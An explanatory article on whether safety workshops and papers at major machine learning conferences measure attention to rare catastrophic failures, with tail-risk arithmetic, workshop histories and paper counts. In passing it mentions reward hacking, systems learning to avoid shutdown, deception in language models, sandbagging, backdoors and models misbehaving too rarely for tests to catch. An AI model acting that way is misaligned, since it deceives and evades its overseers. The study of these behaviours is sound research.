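# Safety workshops and papers at machine learning conferences as a measure of attention to rare catastrophic failures

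## What is counted and what tail risk means

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn patterns from data. Its researchers publish mostly at conferences, and a paper at a leading annual meeting carries roughly the weight of a journal article in other sciences. The three most important general meetings are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) in December, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in spring.

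Since about 2016, all three conferences have hosted a growing number of workshops and papers on reliability, robustness and safety. This growth is an imperfect measure of how much the field worries about rare disasters. Work labeled as safety ranges from studies of image classifiers that misread a dirty road sign to studies of systems that might escape human control. The conferences have also grown so fast that the number of papers on almost any topic can rise.

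### How a paper gets in

The core of each conference is its main track, the peer-reviewed papers published in the proceedings. Under the NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026), authors submit an anonymous paper of at most nine pages, excluding references and appendices. Reviewers score its quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give it an overall score from 1 to 6. The authors may respond, and then an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, considers the reviews and any response and makes the decision with a senior area chair. The main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 (24.52%), according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). NeurIPS's press fact sheet (2025) lists 21,921 technical reviewers for the main track.

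A track is a category that a conference opens for submissions and reviews as a group. Besides the main track, NeurIPS 2026 has one for evaluations and datasets and one for position papers, which argue for a view about where the field should go. Authors must pick a track when they submit and cannot switch later. In a post on contribution types, NeurIPS (2026) sorted some well-known older papers as examples. It put *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) under evaluations and datasets, although the paper is heavily theoretical, because its main contribution is a new measure of fairness. A paper that tests whether a language model could help someone culture a pathogen would probably belong there too. Two large counts of conference papers, in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) and *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), cover only main tracks, so they would leave it out.

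Conferences also divide the main track by subject. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) lists 21 topics, from computer vision to optimization. None is called "safety", and the closest is "Socio-technical aspects of AI". The list is open-ended, so safety papers are welcome, but readers cannot find out how many there are by looking under a topic heading.

NeurIPS selects its workshops from competing proposals, and each lasts one day, for seven to nine hours. Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, describe the purpose as informal discussion of work in progress. Workshop papers are non-archival, meaning they do not appear in the proceedings. ICML (2026) also calls for workshop proposals and runs the chosen ones on the two days after its main conference. Under the NeurIPS handbook, authors may submit work that has already been through a non-archival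 workshop, so a total that adds workshop papers to main-track papers counts some work twice. The total number of workshops has also been rising. NeurIPS held 63 in 2025 and has accepted 102 for this December (NeurIPS, 2026).

### Tail risk

Tail risk is the risk of outcomes that are very unlikely but very harmful. The name comes from the thin ends, or tails, of a probability distribution.

System A fails once in 100 uses, and each failure costs 1 (the unit does not matter). System B fails once in a million uses, and each failure costs 1,000,000. Expected loss per use is the probability of failure times its cost:

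- A: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01
- B: 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1

B is more accurate than A, at 99.9999% against 99%, but its expected harm is 100 times greater. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because it gives every failure the same weight, and nearly all of the harm here comes from a failure that almost never happens.

Rare failures are hard to find by testing. Suppose system A fails about once in 100 uses and system B about once in a million. In 10,000 uses of each, A will fail about 100 times, while B has a 99% chance of not failing at all. Even after a million uses, there is a 37% chance that B has not failed. To be 95% confident that B fails less than once in a million uses, a tester would need about three million uses in a row without a failure.

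Judging B therefore requires knowing its failure rate, which ordinary tests can't measure. If B fails once in a hundred million uses, its expected loss is 0.01, the same as A's, and no test of normal size could tell this version of B from the first. People who doubt that AI poses a serious tail risk can fairly object that multiplying a guessed probability by a guessed loss can give any answer. The reply is that leaving the product out amounts to guessing zero. Others object that expected loss is too lenient because it treats a million small losses as equal to one loss a million times as large. That may be reasonable for dented cars, but it is much less reasonable for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to repair the damage.

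In this example, a team that halves A's failure rate saves 0.005 per use and can show the gain on a benchmark, a standard test set on which researchers compare systems. Halving B's failure rate saves 0.5 per use, 100 times as much, but the improvement would be invisible on the same benchmark of, say, 10,000 items. That makes the second result much harder to publish, at least in a field where higher benchmark scores are favored.

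### Attention, concern and protection

It is easy to confuse attention, concern and protection when discussing how seriously a field takes rare catastrophic failures. Attention is observable effort, such as papers, workshops and citations. Concern is what researchers believe and worry about. Protection is a reduction in how likely such a failure is, or in how much harm it would do.

Concern about a risk, the number of papers on it, and the work done to reduce it can each change independently. A researcher may worry about system B but write papers about system A because experiments on A can be finished before the deadline. Another may publish on B because the subject is fashionable. An engineer who adds a shutdown check to B may halve its expected loss without publishing anything about it.

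The step from attention to protection is the hardest to measure, and a study of reproducibility gives an idea of what measuring it would take. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check tens of thousands of papers for shared code and data, and found that the proportion sharing both rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. To estimate how much of this research other people could reproduce, they used success rates from an earlier study, in which researchers had reproduced results from 6 of 7 papers that shared code and data and 5 of 15 that shared only data. They estimated that the reproducible share rose from 28% to 64%, with wide error bands because the estimate depends heavily on those 22 papers. A similar estimate for safety research would require knowing how much a typical paper lowers B's one-in-a-million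 risk, and there is no obvious way to test that.

### From a worry to a counted paper

A researcher's worry about a rare failure is counted only if the researcher chooses a project on it, submits the result to a conference, and gets it accepted, and a person or a program then labels the paper as being about safety. Whoever does the counting observes only the label.

The number of safety papers counted is only loosely related to the number of researchers who worry about catastrophic failures, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If 2,000 researchers worry about such failures and 5% of them finish a project on the subject in a given year, that makes 100 projects. They submit 80, reviewers accept a quarter of those, and the labelling identifies 90% of the accepted papers, so the count is 18. If a new funder raises the share who finish a project from 5% to 15%, the count triples to 54,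 though the number of worried researchers hasn't changed. If instead the number of worried researchers doubles but jobs in the area become scarce and the share falls to 2.5%, the count stays at 18.

Silva describes AI safety as a community that developed mainly outside universities, with its own terminology and sources. Some of its work is presumably published as online reports and never submitted to a conference. That would make conference counts too low, and it could also make them rise too steeply if the same people later began to submit.

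At the acceptance stage, the NeurIPS handbook tells area chairs that "unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't", to the advantage of mainstream approaches. If that is right, a paper on loss of control may have had worse odds when few reviewers took the idea seriously, and better odds once it became a normal topic. Part of any rise in accepted papers would then reflect reviewers' tastes. Outsiders cannot easily check this at NeurIPS, because a rejected paper becomes public only if its authors opt in.

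Silva's classifier, a language model that sorts papers into categories, reads only the title and abstract. It may therefore label a paper as ordinary machine learning if the authors explain their fear of a catastrophe in the introduction but write about benchmark scores in the abstract. Conversely, it may label an ordinary paper as safety work, since authors write abstracts partly to attract readers. The definition of "safety" also varies between counts.

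The numbers in the invented example also leave out people who join at the second step without being worried, because a supervisor assigned the topic or an employer needed the work done. Their papers may look no different from those of worried researchers.

### Counts and shares

Even a perfect count would be misleading without the size of the conferences for comparison. The table shows the number of accepted main-track papers at NeurIPS and ICLR. The figures up to 2024 come from Ma and colleagues, and those for 2025 come from Silva. The last column shows how many papers a topic would have if it made up 1% of the total every year.

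| Year | NeurIPS | ICLR | Together | 1% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 572 | 80 | 652 | 7 |
| 2017 | 681 | 198 | 879 | 9 |
| 2018 | 1,013 | 336 | 1,349 | 13 |
| 2019 | 1,432 | 502 | 1,934 | 19 |
| 2020 | 1,903 | 685 | 2,588 | 26 |
| 2021 | 2,342 | 859 | 3,201 | 32 |
| 2022 | 2,674 | 1,094 | 3,768 | 38 |
| 2023 | 3,229 | 1,576 | 4,805 | 48 |
| 2024 | 4,036 | 2,261 | 6,297 | 63 |
| 2025 | 5,286 | 3,703 | 8,989 | 90 |

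A topic whose share of papers stayed constant would have gone from 7 papers to 90. Silva's NeurIPS total for 2025 is four lower than the conference's own figure of 5,290, probably because Silva left out papers without a usable abstract. ICML also grew, from 1,084 papers in 2020 to 3,330 in 2025 on Silva's figures. The table stops at 2025 because NeurIPS 2026 runs from 6 to 13 December, according to its October newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026), and any paper count for 2026 is partial until then.

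The growth extends beyond these venues. Coakley and colleagues counted 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024 at five conferences, the three above plus AAAI and IJCAI, which cover artificial intelligence more broadly. IJCAI did not meet in 2014, so the tenfold rise slightly overstates the growth. Without the 789 papers that Ma and colleagues record for IJCAI in 2024, the rise is about ninefold.

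The usual remedy is to report a share, the counted papers divided by all papers accepted at the same venues in the same year. Silva does this explicitly to avoid confusing growth in a subject with growth in the conferences. A subject's share can fall even as its count rises. Ma and colleagues had a language model sort the papers of seven conferences into nine fields, one field per paper. Papers in representation learning and optimization, roughly the study of how models encode their data and how to train them efficiently, more than tripled from 457 in 2017 to 1,443 in 2024. Over the same years the total for all nine fields rose from 2,689 to 12,108, so the field's share fell from 17.0% to 11.9%.

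Growth in a category's paper count equals growth in its share of papers multiplied by growth in the size of the conferences. Representation learning's share fell by 30%, but the conferences grew 4.5-fold, so its count grew about 3.2-fold. The count for interpretability, fairness and applications grew more than tenfold, from 90 papers to 938. Its share grew 2.3-fold, but most of the increase came from the conferences getting bigger.

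Shares can also mislead because they must add up to 100%, so rapid growth in one field lowers the shares of others even if nobody leaves them. Over those seven years, computer vision grew from 7.7% to 14.8% of the papers, and multimodal learning, which combines images, text and sound, grew from 3.2% to 8.8%. Their combined gain is larger than representation learning's loss. Some of that loss may only reflect how papers were classified, since a paper on how a model encodes images and text together could be counted as either multimodal or representation learning.

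If making system B safe takes a fixed amount of work, the number of safety papers is the better measure, and 1,443 papers are more than 457 however many other papers are published. Safety's share of all papers is better for judging the field's priorities. The share is arguably also the better guide to tail risk, since many of the other papers at the same conferences help build more capable systems, which probably need more safety work.

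## Workshops and conference tracks since 2016

Counting safety papers requires someone to label each one. Workshops are easier to find because their organizers choose a title and write a call for papers describing the work they want. The calls since 2016 show what some people hoped the field would study, and the lists of accepted papers show what researchers produced.

### Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild

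The first Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshop took place in New York on June 23, 2016, as part of ICML. Four of its six organizers were academics: Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang of Stanford, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, and Adrian Weller of Cambridge. The other two, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI systems far more capable than people.

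In the call for papers, *CfP*, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone could be confident that a system that had worked well in the past would keep working on new or hostile inputs. His examples were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants, and he was particularly interested in cases "where the cost of failure is high". Expected loss also depends on the probability of failure, which the call addresses only through an interest in methods with performance guarantees.

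The workshop met again in Barcelona on December 9, 2016, at NIPS, the old name of NeurIPS. Steinhardt's second *CfP* (2016) had five themes:

- robustness to novel inputs, hostile inputs and corrupted training data
- awareness, meaning that a system recognizes when it can no longer make reliable predictions, and signals it
- adaptation to large changes in the environment
- value learning, or how a system with complicated aims can learn what its users want
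- monitoring, or how people can judge whether a large system is performing well

Value learning, the theme closest to the fear that a capable system will pursue the wrong goal, is missing from the official NIPS program for *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, which lists the other four themes. The abstract for the third edition, at ICML in 2017, lists three and includes monitoring only as one of the human factors to consider. Conference programs alone therefore don't show that the organizers invited work on value learning in 2016.

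The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge co-sponsored the Barcelona workshop. On its website, CSER describes such workshops as a way to "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish. It reports that the Barcelona meeting featured 29 papers on AI safety and encouraged leading researchers to publish on the subject.

The workshop is a doubtful measure of how worried the field was, because people who already worried about catastrophe helped pay for it to draw in people who did not yet work on the problem. If they succeeded, some of the later growth in safety papers is the result of their effort. A researcher who sent a paper to Barcelona may also just have had a suitable result and wanted to attend. CSER was generous in describing all 29 papers as AI safety, since a paper on corrupted training data would have fitted the call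 even if its author considered it statistics.

### SafeML and its 35 papers

ICLR first hosted workshops on separate topics in 2019. One was SafeML, held in New Orleans on May 6. Four of its eight organizers were from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their call, ICLR's *SafeML2019* (2019), divided safety into three parts.

Specification means defining what a system is for. One way it can fail is reward hacking, in which a system scores points in a way its designers did not intend. Robustness means designing a system to withstand disturbances. Assurance means watching, understanding and controlling a system before and during its use. One problem in assurance is that a system may learn to avoid being switched off if an interruption reduces its reward.

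Under robustness, the organizers asked whether developers can ensure that a trained system "never fails catastrophically, or bound this probability". Of the calls described here, this one addresses tail risk most directly. A tester would need a bound on the probability of failure for a system like B in the earlier example, which fails once in a million uses but causes enormous harm when it does.

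*ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019), an organizer's account, lists only 5 of the workshop's 35 accepted papers under long-term safety or value alignment, the problem of making advanced systems pursue what people want. Fourteen were on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a model fail. The other 16 covered interpretability (5), safe reinforcement learning (3), other robustness (3), fairness (2), verification (2) and privacy (1). According to Krakovna, the accepted papers were skewed toward adversarial examples because half of the near-term submissions were on that topic.

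Even the five long-term papers varied in subject. One proposed a private market in regulatory services, supervised by government. Another showed that a learning agent can have an incentive to change its task instead of solving it, like a household robot that wakes its owner early because this makes it easier to predict when the owner will want coffee. Two dealt more directly with disasters. Kenton and colleagues trained agents in small simulated worlds and measured how often they avoided catastrophes in worlds they had not seen. Combining several models helped, as did training a separate classifier to block dangerous actions. Kosoy designed an algorithm that avoids traps by handing some decisions to an outside adviser.

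The 14 papers on adversarial examples could arguably count as work on rare failures. A model that misreads a specially altered image may almost never encounter such an image by accident, so the failure is rare until an attacker makes it common. Methods may also carry over, and the workshop's panelists observed that a system gaming its reward resembles one that has found an adversarial example in that reward.

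However, the usual failure in such papers is a mislabeled picture, which does little harm. Ian Goodfellow, a researcher on adversarial examples, urged others in his workshop talk to look beyond small changes to an original image. The panelists also warned that solutions to near-term problems might not transfer to long-term ones. On balance, the count of five long-term papers is a better estimate of the workshop's attention to catastrophe than the total of 35, though it is probably still a little high.

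### Later series

The workshop *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* ran at ICML in 2019, 2020 and 2021. The 2019 abstract gives the example of a classifier for handwritten digits that confidently assigns a digit to a picture of a cat. The organizers wanted models that express doubt when they should and cope with unseen and worst-case inputs. In 2021, Lakshminarayanan, Hendrycks and colleagues described the workshop's aim as ensuring that deep learning systems are robust and reliable, again with self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis as the applications.

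The 2021 edition's list, *Accepted Papers*, has 108 titles. Nineteen mention out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike those in the training set, and another nine mention anomalies, outliers or novelty. One title contains the word "safety". Two contain "long tail" or "long-tailed", but these terms refer to kinds of example that are rare in a dataset, such as an animal that appears in only a few photographs.

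This research is relevant to tail risk only if strange inputs cause the rare failures. A detector for strange inputs could catch system B's one failure in a million in time if such an input caused it, but would have nothing to detect if B failed on an ordinary-looking input, say because it learned the wrong goal in training. One of the 108 papers, on "objective robustness" in reinforcement learning, seems to be about the second kind of failure.

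The most explicit attempt to put catastrophe on a conference program was the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety in 2022. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the online workshops. Its organizers believed it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasize existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. They offered $100,000 in prizes and reserved half for authors who explained well how their work related to existential risk from AI.

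The organizers' claim to be first is plausible because the 2016 calls never mention extinction, although a center for the study of existential risk had co-sponsored a workshop six years earlier. The prize money makes later counts of papers that discuss existential risk harder to interpret, because an author with a finished paper on image classifiers could add a paragraph about extinction for a chance at the money. Some of those paragraphs were no doubt sincere, but counting papers doesn't show which ones.

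The Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) workshop began at NeurIPS in 2023. Anwar, Krueger and colleagues (2023) wanted researchers to address the risks and harms of language models from the early stages of development. For the second edition, Anwar, Krueger and colleagues (2024) wanted to bring together people who work on AI safety and people who work on fairness, accountability and ethics, two groups with different concerns.

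The schedule for that day, on the workshop's NeurIPS site, lists six contributed talks. One is on manipulation and deception that emerge in language models trained on user feedback, and another is on fairness. The rest cover jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), multilingual safety, methods for making models forget information, and a way of summarizing a model's behavior. About one talk in six is about catastrophe, but a person counting workshops would have to decide whether to count the whole workshop as being about it.

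SoLaR then moved to a newer meeting, the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), which hosted the third edition in Montreal in October 2025 (COLM, *Third Workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) 2025*, 2025). David Duvenaud, who had been an organizer in Barcelona nine years earlier, gave an invited talk on power-seeking by institutions and states after the arrival of human-level AI. A count limited to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR would show SoLaR disappearing that year, although it had only moved to another conference.

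The Mexico City program for NeurIPS (2025) includes a new workshop with a similar name, Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models. One of its organizers, Yejin Choi, had helped to run SoLaR the year before. The harms listed in the workshop's abstract are bias, misinformation, privacy violations, environmental damage and unintended social consequences.

In April 2026, the ICLR workshop *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, which covered interpretability, robustness and safety, accepted more than 140 papers. Their titles are a good sample of the work now called "trustworthy". Eight concern backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. Six mention deception, sabotage, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) or AI control, which means methods for staying safe even if a model is working against its overseers. Two deal with rarity, one on whether leading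 models can take actions at low probabilities and the other on how long a language model runs before it produces something unsafe.

A model that can act at chosen low probabilities could misbehave too rarely for ordinary tests to catch, as with system B's failures. Two of more than 140 papers is a small share, but none of the 108 titles at the 2021 workshop addresses a system that might hide its bad behavior this way.

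The newest series, Agents in the Wild, covers AI systems that act by themselves, for example by using a web browser. *Agents in the Wild*, by Song, Wang and colleagues, presented the first edition, at ICLR 2026, as the first dedicated venue for the safety and security of such systems. The reason it gave was that agents act autonomously and make irreversible decisions. Many catastrophes are irreversible, but so are some minor mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight, and the call for the second edition covers everything from alignment to hallucination and benchmarks.

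Some of the same people recur in the lists of organizers. Weller helped run both 2016 workshops and SafeML. Dietterich was an organizer at ICML in 2016 and again for Uncertainty and Robustness in 2021, alongside Silvia Chiappa, who had worked on SafeML. Dawn Song of Berkeley helped organize Agents in the Wild and the 2025 workshop in Mexico City. *Socially Responsible Machine Learning*, by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, describes a 2022 ICLR workshop that she also helped organize. This overlap makes the number of workshops weaker evidence of wide concern than it would be if a separate group had run each one, but most of the names in the newer lists do not appear in the older ones.

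Workshops also vary in size, which a simple count does not reflect. SafeML drew around 100 people. The organizers of the first Agents in the Wild received 235 submissions and expected more than 800 attendees.

### How the conferences choose

Conferences choose their workshops from submitted proposals, and getting accepted has become much harder. Sedghi and colleagues accepted 63 of 106 proposals for NeurIPS 2022, or 59%. For 2026, NeurIPS received 477 proposals, of which 454 were valid, and accepted 102, or 22% of the valid ones. There were about 4.3 times as many valid proposals as total proposals in 2022, but only 1.6 times as many accepted workshops.

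The number of rooms limits how many workshops NeurIPS can hold. *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) promises each workshop one room. The conference meets in three cities this year, and Zamzmi and colleagues' guidance for proposals puts the capacity of Paris and Atlanta at 9 to 13 workshops a day each, or at most 26 per city over two days. Atlanta has reached that limit with 26 workshops, and Paris has exceeded it with 28.

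At least two reviewers assess each proposal. The chairs then select workshops within the ceiling, weighing the reviews together with the mix of research areas, applications and theory. If several strong proposals cover similar ground, the guidance allows the chairs to accept one or two. Under the guidance, belonging to an existing series neither helps nor hurts a proposal, and organizers should explain why their workshop is needed now. This may put workshops on standing problems such as very rare failures at a disadvantage, because the need for them changes little from year to year.

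ICML is even stricter. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (2026) describes how Neu and Paquette, the two chairs, selected workshops without outside reviewers. They received 247 proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and cut these to about 70 that they were confident would all have made great workshops. They then compared proposals on similar topics side by side and kept 44. They acknowledge that this last stage involved subjective decisions and their personal taste as scientists.

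At least 60 of the 247 proposals had a variation of "agentic AI" in the title, and the chairs accepted only a handful of these to leave space for other subjects. Their published list has 43 of the 44 accepted workshops, and 8 of those titles contain "agent" or "agentic". If the chairs counted agent proposals the same way, they accepted about 13% of them and about 19% of the others.

The effect on a count of accepted workshops can be large. Suppose 10% of proposals are about safety in both 2022 and 2026, and the chairs accept them at the average rate. Safety proposals rise from about 11 to 45, but accepted safety workshops rise only from 6 to 10. If the chairs instead decide that the 45 proposals overlap and accept only two, the number of accepted workshops falls from 6 to 2, even though interest, as measured by proposals, more than quadrupled.

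Proposals are a better measure of demand than acceptances, but the conferences publish only totals and a few remarks, and the rejected proposals stay private. In 2022, Sedghi and colleagues listed reinforcement learning, federated learning, privacy, fairness, causality and language processing as subjects with many submissions, and did not mention safety. In 2026, Neu and Paquette described a wide range of less common subjects, from philosophy, ethics and governance to wireless networking.

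Proposals are also a flawed measure. One team can submit to every conference, and NeurIPS now bars anyone from appearing on more than two proposals. Proposals have also become easier to write. The NeurIPS chairs reserve the right to reject any that contain content invented by a language model, which suggests that they expected to receive some.

### Counting the titles

Accepted workshops can be counted from their public titles, but the result depends on which of four rules is used. The first rule includes a title if it contains "safe", "safety", "secure" or "security". The second adds words for reliability, robustness and trust. The third follows the broad definition of safety and also adds words for privacy, fairness and interpretability. The fourth instead includes titles that refer to rare or catastrophic failure.

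| Program | Titles | Safety or security | Plus reliability, robustness, trust | Plus privacy, fairness, interpretability | Rare or catastrophic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2016 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 60 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| ICML 2026 | 43 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 102 | 4 | 13 | 19 | 0 |

The 2016 titles come from the workshop book for the Barcelona meeting (NIPS, 2016), with two-day workshops listed once. The 2022 list has 60 titles, including one marked as canceled, although the chairs announced 63. The NeurIPS 2026 list is preliminary, and nobody can count the papers yet because the workshops meet from December 11 to 13.

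Under the second rule, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild was the only match in 2016, 2% of the program, and the 13 matches for 2026 are 12.7%. The program only doubled in size over that period, so the conference's general growth doesn't explain the more than sixfold rise in share. However, with one more match in 2016, the share would have risen only about threefold. The increase since 2022 is weaker evidence. At the 2022 rate of 5 in 60, the 102 workshops in 2026 would include 8 or 9 matches, and chance and the chairs' taste could easily account for the difference between that and 13.

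Four NeurIPS 2026 titles match the strictest rule. One is Agents in the Wild, and the others are on language model security, the safety of children who use AI, and secure quantum machine learning. Only Agents in the Wild seems likely to spend much time on systems that do irreversible damage by themselves.

The rules also miss ICML's Technical AI Governance Research and its workshop on pluralistic alignment. Adding "alignment" or "aligned" would bring in two more NeurIPS 2026 titles, one of them for a workshop on personalized long-term memory.

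No title in any of the four programs refers to rare or catastrophic failure. A keyword search for "extinction" would return *AI & Science: Evolution or Extinction?* from the NeurIPS 2026 list, but that title appears to refer to the extinction of science as people now practice it. ICML's *Failure Modes in Agentic AI* and a workshop on "unknown unknowns" are closer to the topic, though neither title refers specifically to failures that are both very rare and very harmful.

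The zeros in the last column show that rare catastrophe has not become a heading under which people organize workshops. The 2022 program also scores zero, though one workshop that year, the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety, paid authors to write about human extinction. Organizers need to attract attendees and persuade the chairs to accept their proposal, and a gloomy title may help with neither. Zamzmi and colleagues also ask for topics that matter to "an appreciable fraction" of the conference's community, which favors broad titles. To find out whether workshops discuss rare catastrophe, someone has to read the papers.

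### One workshop, three entries

Adding the 2026 conferences together can also count the same workshop series more than once. Agents in the Wild appears three times, at ICLR in the spring, ICML in July, and NeurIPS in December. The organizers explain that they planned a second edition, ICML's *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild* (2026), because the situation had grown more urgent, as new software let communities of agents interact with little human oversight. In the abstract for NeurIPS's *The Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild*, they write that the risks are no longer hypothetical.

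ICML had accepted the second edition by April 1, before ICLR's workshops took place at the end of that month, so the organizers could report only anticipated attendance for the first.

Under the strictest rule, six workshops at ICML and NeurIPS in 2026 qualify, but they belong to only five series. Under the second rule, 19 qualify, but Trustworthy AI for Good also appears on both conferences' lists, apparently as one series, so 17 is a closer count of distinct series. Whether to remove the repeats depends on the purpose of the count. Three editions of a workshop need three sets of rooms, reviewers and speakers, but they are weak evidence that three groups of people have independently started to worry.

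The same paper can also appear at more than one venue. The second edition at ICML was open to unpublished work, papers under review elsewhere and papers recently accepted elsewhere, subject to the other venues' rules. One paper could therefore appear at a workshop in April, at another in July and in the NeurIPS main track in December.

### Tracks and subject areas

Every author submitting to a conference has to pick a subject area, and these areas change less from year to year than workshops do. AAAI has gone furthest in giving safety its own place, opening a special track on safe and robust AI for its 2023 meeting and one on AI alignment for 2025. ICLR's subject areas for 2025 included one that grouped alignment with fairness, safety, privacy and societal considerations. None of the 21 topics in the NeurIPS call for 2026 has safety in its name.

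A new subject area is a sign that the program chairs expect enough papers to fill it, and it may give authors reviewers who know the subject. It also changes the labels on work that would have existed anyway. Suppose 200 papers a year study training models to resist adversarial examples, and all of them are submitted to a general deep learning area. If the conference then adds a safety area and 80 of the next year's 200 papers are submitted there, the count of papers in the safety area rises from 0 to 80, even if researchers are no more worried about safety than before.

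Conference labels can also lead to overcounting. If a conference merges safety into a wider area, its labels no longer separate a paper on biased hiring software from one on a model that deceives its overseers. A total for ICLR's combined area would therefore fit only the broad definition of safety, while a total for AAAI's alignment track would be closer to the narrow one. A difference between the two totals would reflect the wording of the two forms more than any difference between the researchers at the two conferences.

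Counts based on titles and abstracts, such as Silva's, avoid the drop-down menu but are still partly subject to the effect, because an author who submits to a safety track has a reason to emphasize safety in the abstract. A paper presented one year as improving accuracy on corrupted images may be resubmitted the next as making deployment safer, with the same experiments.

Publication rules also differ between workshops. NeurIPS workshop papers stay out of the proceedings, but *SafeAI 2022* (2022), a two-day AAAI workshop on AI safety in Vancouver, planned to publish its papers through CEUR-WS, an online series that keeps papers permanently. A bibliographic database could therefore include a paper from that workshop and miss one of the same quality from the NeurIPS safety workshop held later that year.

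## How many papers are about safety

The conferences do not label safety papers consistently, so several teams have searched the accepted papers for them. In one count, the share of safety papers has been flat since 2019, but in another it has risen 25-fold over nearly the same years and at some of the same conferences. The counts use very different definitions of safety, and each has its own errors.

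### Counting by keyword

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts papers through 2025. Stanford's researchers searched for keywords related to "responsible AI" among the papers accepted at six conferences. Four are general AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), and two are smaller meetings on the ethics and social effects of AI (AIES and FAccT).

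The report tracks four subtopics of responsible AI: privacy and data governance, fairness and bias, transparency and explainability, and security and safety. Its example of safety is an industrial control system that switches to manual control when it detects too many anomalies.

The number of matching papers grew 4.6-fold, from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, but the conferences grew too. In 2025, responsible AI made up 7.6% to 8.0% of the papers at each of the four general conferences. Stanford HAI describes this share as flat since 2019.

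Dividing Stanford's counts by Silva's totals of accepted papers for the same six conferences gives a rough check:

| Year | Responsible AI papers | Share of accepted papers | Security and safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 489 | 9.0% | 168 | 3.1% |
| 2021 | 644 | 10.3% | 215 | 3.4% |
| 2022 | 696 | 10.5% | 285 | 4.3% |
| 2023 | 992 | 11.6% | 276 | 3.2% |
| 2024 | 1,278 | 10.9% | 521 | 4.4% |
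| 2025 | 1,521 | 9.5% | 641 | 4.0% |

These shares are above 8% because they include AIES and FAccT, where more than half of the papers match. The overall share rose by more than a quarter up to 2023 and then lost most of the gain, so "flat" is a fair description only when comparing the first and last years.

The security and safety share relates more closely to tail risk, and it rose by less than a third over five years. This subtopic added the most papers in 2025, but by Stanford HAI's own figures it grew 23% while privacy grew 33%. Stanford HAI nonetheless calls security and safety the largest and fastest-growing subtopic.

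AAAI shows how noisy the method can be. About 13% of its papers matched in 2024, but only 8% did in 2025. By Silva's totals, the number of matching papers fell from roughly 330 to roughly 255 while the conference grew by a quarter. Interest in responsible AI at AAAI probably didn't drop that much in a year, especially as the conference opened a track on AI alignment in 2025. It seems more likely that the search covered a different set of AAAI papers, although Stanford HAI gives no reason for the drop.

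The AAAI figure also affects the overall growth rate. If AAAI had been at 8% in 2024 as well, the six conferences would have had about 1,150 responsible AI papers that year, and growth in 2025 would have been about 32% instead of the 19% that Stanford HAI reports.

Keyword searches count some irrelevant papers and miss some relevant ones. Silva points out that "alignment" can mean getting a system to follow human values or lining up two images, and that "bias" can be a social prejudice or a statistical error. Searches also miss papers that use newer terms than those on the keyword list. The abstract of a paper on jailbreaks could easily omit the word "safety".

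### Counting with a language model

A language model can take the context of a word into account. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, presents a tracker that covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese language model, read the title and abstract of each paper and sorted it into one of four classes:

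- AI safety, for work on the most advanced systems and on misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that people did not intend
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class:

| Year | Papers in the safety class | Safety's share | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
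| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (partial) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The last row covers only ICLR and ICML because NeurIPS 2026 meets in December. Adding NeurIPS will raise the number of papers but may not change the 2026 share much, since the three conferences have had similar shares so far.

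The tracker's definition is much closer to catastrophe than Stanford's, but it still doesn't measure how relevant a paper is to catastrophe. The team considered scoring papers for relevance to existential risk but decided against it, because language models judged this poorly and even people's judgments could conflict.

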